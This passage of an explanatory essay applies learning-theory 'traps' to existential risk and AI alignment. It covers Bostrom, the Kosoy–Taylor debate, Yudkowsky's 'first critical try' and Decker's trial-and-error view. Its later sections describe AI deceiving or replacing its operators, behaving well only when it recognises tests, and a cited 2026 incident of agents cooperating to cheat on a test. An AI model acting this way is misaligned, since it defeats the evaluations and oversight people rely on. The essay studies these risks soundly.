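The proposal assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects, and that the mentor can tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible. It would also restrict the learner to plans that the mentor could have explained, which limits how far the learner can surpass the mentor. Kosoy has suggested analysing the idea formally by treating the mentor as a second learner, but the existing theorems all treat the mentor as a fixed policy.

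## What do these results say about dangers that humanity meets only once?

A mentor can tell a learner which actions are fatal, but nobody can do this for humanity as a whole. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity cannot use trial and error against the worst dangers either, because the lesson would come too late. He called these dangers existential risks, which he defined as risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

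Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. The owner of a stolen car can recover, while genocide is final for the people it destroys. Thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but Bostrom considers it endurable. An existential catastrophe affects everyone and is final. In the terms of learning theory, humanity has a single run and such a catastrophe is a trap. One person's death ends only that person's run, and the survivors can learn from it. Bostrom says that people learned in this way to cope with poisonous foods, epidemics and earthquakes, which they encountered many times.

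Bostrom's alternative to trial and error is foresight, which requires evidence about disasters that have never happened. Such evidence sometimes exists. For example, physicists have speculated that a particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Bostrom's main reassurance is that cosmic rays already collide in nature at far higher energy densities without causing harm. But he warns that a new experiment might combine other important factors in a way that has not occurred in nature.

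A danger can be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense even if the trap isn't real. Before the first atomic explosion, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities they have at the time. The builders' hypothesis class included a world with this trap, but the true world did not have it.

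### History as a series of episodes

In her 2018 research agenda, Vanessa Kosoy asked how humanity had avoided traps so far. Children explore a lot and rely on their parents to keep them out of danger. The parents learned from earlier generations, and evolution supplied some knowledge through DNA, but this chain must begin somewhere. Kosoy hypothesised that humanity happens to live in a favourable world and, on some level, knows it. One person or small group can rarely do anything that traps everyone, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history is therefore very roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

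She later made a similar argument about evolution. In billions of years, no gene sequence has destroyed all life on Earth, which suggests that destruction on that scale is hard to cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to notice if one had. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes evolution and markets as backstops for the faster learners within them. For example, a firm may plan badly for years, but eventually it goes bankrupt and better-run firms take its customers. Because there is only one humanity, it can't rely on this kind of correction, which needs many learners whose failures stay separate.

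Even a single human life is only roughly like an episode, because a reset restores the starting state, while each generation inherits the weapons and climate the previous one left. The comparison holds only while the damage from each life stays small.

Kosoy hoped to make the idea precise by limiting how far a learner may depart from ordinary behaviour. In a simple version, suppose ordinary behaviour leads to a trap with probability ε over some period, and no course of events is more than k times as likely under a new policy as under ordinary behaviour. The new policy then leads to a trap with probability at most kε. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and k is 100, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. However large k is, the limit rules out actions that nobody would ordinarily take, so the method offers no safe way to try something entirely new.

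### Learning or thinking?

Jessica Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking, not just by learning. One of her examples was the response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. That response took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could acquire alone in a lifetime. Her other example was nuclear war, which people can't learn to avoid by trial and error. She accepted that people learn the principles of good thinking, but argued that these principles carry over to new situations better than learning theory can prove.

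Part of the disagreement was about the word "learning", by which Kosoy meant only that the learner starts out not knowing its environment. A learner that works out the right action by reasoning still counts, so the impossibility results apply to it too. She also saw no conflict between her hypothesis and knowledge that takes many lifetimes to build, since a learner in a later episode can use what earlier episodes revealed.

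Kosoy doubted that CFCs were good evidence for Taylor's view, because no small group could easily have destroyed humanity with them and, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent. On this account, people were reasoning about a mistake they had survived, which fits Bostrom's decision to class ozone loss as endurable.

Nuclear war is a better example for Taylor's argument. Taylor pointed out that fully exploring the present world would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that people already know enough from earlier experience to see this is a bad idea, and that a good learner does not test what it already knows. Thompson sampling, for example, never acts on a hypothesis it has ruled out.

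Taylor then asked what such a learner would do if it gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, perhaps because war would destroy other dangerous technology. With Thompson sampling, the learner would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it chose a hypothesis. If its beliefs stayed the same, it would probably have started one by the fourteenth choice. Kosoy suggested that the learner could first discard the hypothesis that war is beneficial, because the learner's initial peaceful policy would look much worse under that hypothesis than under the more likely one. She had not worked this out formally, and her suggestion would mean dropping the hypothesis without evidence against it.

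Taylor's own solution was to maximise expected reward under a fixed prior, as AIXI does, instead of requiring low regret in every world. Such a learner, if it is 95% sure that a war would be harmful, will always keep the peace when the possible harm and the possible benefit are equally large.

Kosoy objected that such a learner can suffer from "Bayesian paranoia". As with the dogmatic prior, it might never raise its left arm for fear of going to hell. She thought that some optimism was part of being rational and had a good track record. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions arguably knew too little to be sure that they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. (Only a world that survived its experiments could have such a record.)

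Taylor eventually agreed that Kosoy had identified something that needs explaining. Evolution tries many priors, so it is no coincidence that animals ended up with a good one. But the existence of a simple prior that works well in this universe is a fact about the universe that Bayesian theory alone does not explain.

### What would make a world safe to explore?

Kosoy suggested that the world might have layers, each safe to explore once the learner knows the previous one. In this picture, evolution explores first. Humanity then explores faster, using the knowledge evolution built into it. Individuals and small groups explore faster still, and AI might come next.

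In her formal version, a learner A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ and runs for a time T₀, short enough that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. A more powerful learner A₁ then takes over with everything A₀ has observed, and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁, and so on. The total risk is at most

ε₀T₀ + ε₁T₁ + ε₂T₂ + …

If the first learner has a risk of one in a million per year for 10,000 years, and the second has a risk of one in 10,000 per year for 100 years, each adds at most 1% to the total risk. An endless series of such learners would be safe only if these contributions shrank quickly enough.

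Kosoy saw that this condition might add almost nothing, because it depends on the whole prior and might amount to assuming that the prior is learnable. Whether something counts as a trap also depends on how a theorist divides the possibilities into environments. If a fair coin inside the two-button world decides which button is good, there is only one environment, and the best policy for it wins half the time, so neither button counts as a trap. Taylor thought the research was worthwhile, but expected the real world not to meet the condition and would not trust an algorithm that was safe only in worlds that met it.

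Kosoy also proposed an optimistic prior, which gives more weight to worlds where the learner can do well despite its ignorance. The weight of environment μ is proportional to

ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · Reg(π, μ)),

where ξ₀ is an ordinary prior, β sets the degree of optimism, and π is a slightly randomised version of the best policy under the new weights. The weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on the weights, so a solution must make the two consistent.

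In the two-button world, the proposal can make the learner confident in its choice without any evidence. Suppose the ordinary prior gives even odds, β is 5 and the policy is not randomised. In one solution, the learner gives odds of e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, that A is the good button, and presses A. In another, it gives the same odds for B and presses B. Taylor called the proposal a hack because it assumes that the world is kind without explaining why. She compared it to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

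Taylor offered some physical reasons why people can avoid many traps:

- The laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, so knowledge gained in one place applies in another.
- Most actions have local effects, which fade after a while, for example into heat.
- Small things often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation.
- Where a small change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, somebody has often designed the system, and at least some people can understand it.

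Kosoy replied that several of these amount to assuming that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody takes unusual actions too far. Physical processes on a human scale are irreversible, but a long-lasting source of usable energy such as the sun lets people undo much of the damage they cause.

She also pointed to analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions. Anyone who knows such a function exactly in one region can calculate it everywhere else, whereas a computer program with an "if" clause may behave differently outside the region tested. But the knowledge has to be exact, because a small error in one region can become large elsewhere. For example, the function 0.001 · x¹⁰ stays within 0.001 of zero between 0 and 1 but reaches ten million at x = 10. With imperfect measurements, smoothness helps most with situations close to those already observed.

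Technology can also weaken these protections by increasing the damage that one person or small group can do. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes engineered viruses and self-replicating microscopic machines, either of which a single malicious person might release. If such weapons became available, humanity could no longer treat each person's life as an episode whose failures it would recover from.

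### The first critical try

People have also applied these ideas to the danger from advanced AI. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and the first critical try is the first time people operate an AI powerful enough that a failure of alignment would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

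Yudkowsky thinks that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas for alignment worked. Learning theorists call this kind of return a reset. He attributes most of the danger to the lack of one, and does not claim that alignment is impossible.

Before the critical try, people can learn only from weaker systems. Yudkowsky agrees that these provide plenty of information, but doubts that it will apply to more powerful ones. A more powerful AI has options that a weaker one lacks, such as successfully deceiving or replacing its operators, and some problems may appear only once it has those options. Researchers could try to bring about these problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every important one, produce it in a weak system, and find a solution that also works on stronger systems.

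### Can smaller failures teach enough?

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects trial and error to work for AI alignment. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections and engineers move on to the next problem. Engineers also find many faults without a crash, through testing, backup systems and monitoring. Decker doubts that anyone can align a technology before it exists. He points out that people who wrote about AI risk in the 2000s expected AI to be a hand-written program and did not anticipate machine learning.

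The comparison leaves out an advantage of aviation. A crash destroys one aircraft, and the rest of the fleet can keep flying with better engines. Decker's point about testing does not depend on this advantage, but it requires the tests to reveal how an AI will behave when it is more powerful.

Scott Alexander challenged this assumption in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026). In his thought experiment, demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he does neither. They then plan to make a million copies of him, and of each of his friends, and give the copies superhuman strength. The demons expect no trouble, because beatings have always worked. But a slave who has accepted his position and one waiting for a chance to rebel may behave identically while they are weak. Moore's sealed machine with a hidden counter poses the same problem, since it passes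 every test that ends before the counter runs out.

The value of testing depends on how differently safe and dangerous systems behave during the tests. Suppose a safe system fails 1% of tests and a dangerous one fails 10%, independently each time. In 100 tests, the safe system will fail about once and the dangerous one about ten times, so the testers can usually tell them apart. If the dangerous system can recognise tests and behaves like the safe one during them, both will fail about once. By the two-world argument given earlier, any rule for deciding whether to use the system must then be wrong at least half the time for one of the two kinds, no matter how many of these tests are run.

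Some of Yudkowsky's critics think that testers can avoid this problem with honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave that an AI cannot distinguish from real ones. A less hopeful reader, replying to Decker, said that AI systems had already shown signs of knowing when they were being tested. The reader also argued that when training makes a system behave well, researchers cannot tell whether its goals have changed or it has only learned what they expect.

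Other replies rely on the record so far. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that improvements in AI capability have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and that this suggests they will continue to. Paul Christiano has compared alignment to selective breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thinks it might fail only far beyond current human abilities.

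These arguments depend on good behaviour carrying over from tested systems to untested ones. A PAC guarantee does not support that step, because it covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well in training and still act unsafely in a different setting.

Alexander cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents cooperated to cheat on a test despite ordinary alignment training. Both sides can use it as evidence, because the training did not prevent the cheating but the failure came early enough for investigators to study it. Alexander notes that some research finds misbehaviour learned in one kind of training does not immediately spread to other settings, which slightly weakens the incident as evidence for his own view.

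Gradual deployment would apply Kosoy's idea of layers to AI. People would study each generation of systems before building a slightly more powerful one. This can be safe only if they learn enough from each generation about the next. Even then, the risks from each generation add up.

### From worst cases to probabilities

Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain on the current path, while Decker expects alignment by default. The impossibility theorem does not settle which of them is right, because it concerns the worst case and the actual risk depends on how likely each possible world is. Each estimate depends on beliefs about AI that cannot come from learning theory.

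According to another of Decker's readers, both sides expect future AI to resemble current AI, only smarter, and much of their disagreement is about whether current AI is aligned. Researchers can gather evidence on that question without a catastrophe, although the evidence would be harder to interpret if a system behaved well only when watched.

### Is it safe to wait?

Never developing a dangerous technology could also be a trap, even if everyone survived, if humanity needed that technology to flourish. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. A temporary delay need not be a trap, provided that people can use the time to learn and nobody else takes the irreversible step meanwhile.

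Decker doubts both conditions in his reply to *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI development at a high level of capability and using the time for alignment research. He argues that researchers will discover little of importance about systems they cannot yet study, and that a pause would let less careful companies catch up. One reader answered that the proposal calls for a worldwide slowdown, during which researchers would study real, already capable systems.

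Yudkowsky also thinks that restraint by the leading developers only buys time, because progress in hardware and software would let more and more people build a dangerous AI. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes the difficulty as having to learn how to direct AI before anyone builds an undirected superintelligence. It predicts that AI systems will become useful for making AI more capable long before they can help with alignment. If so, using them as research assistants could shorten the time left for learning.
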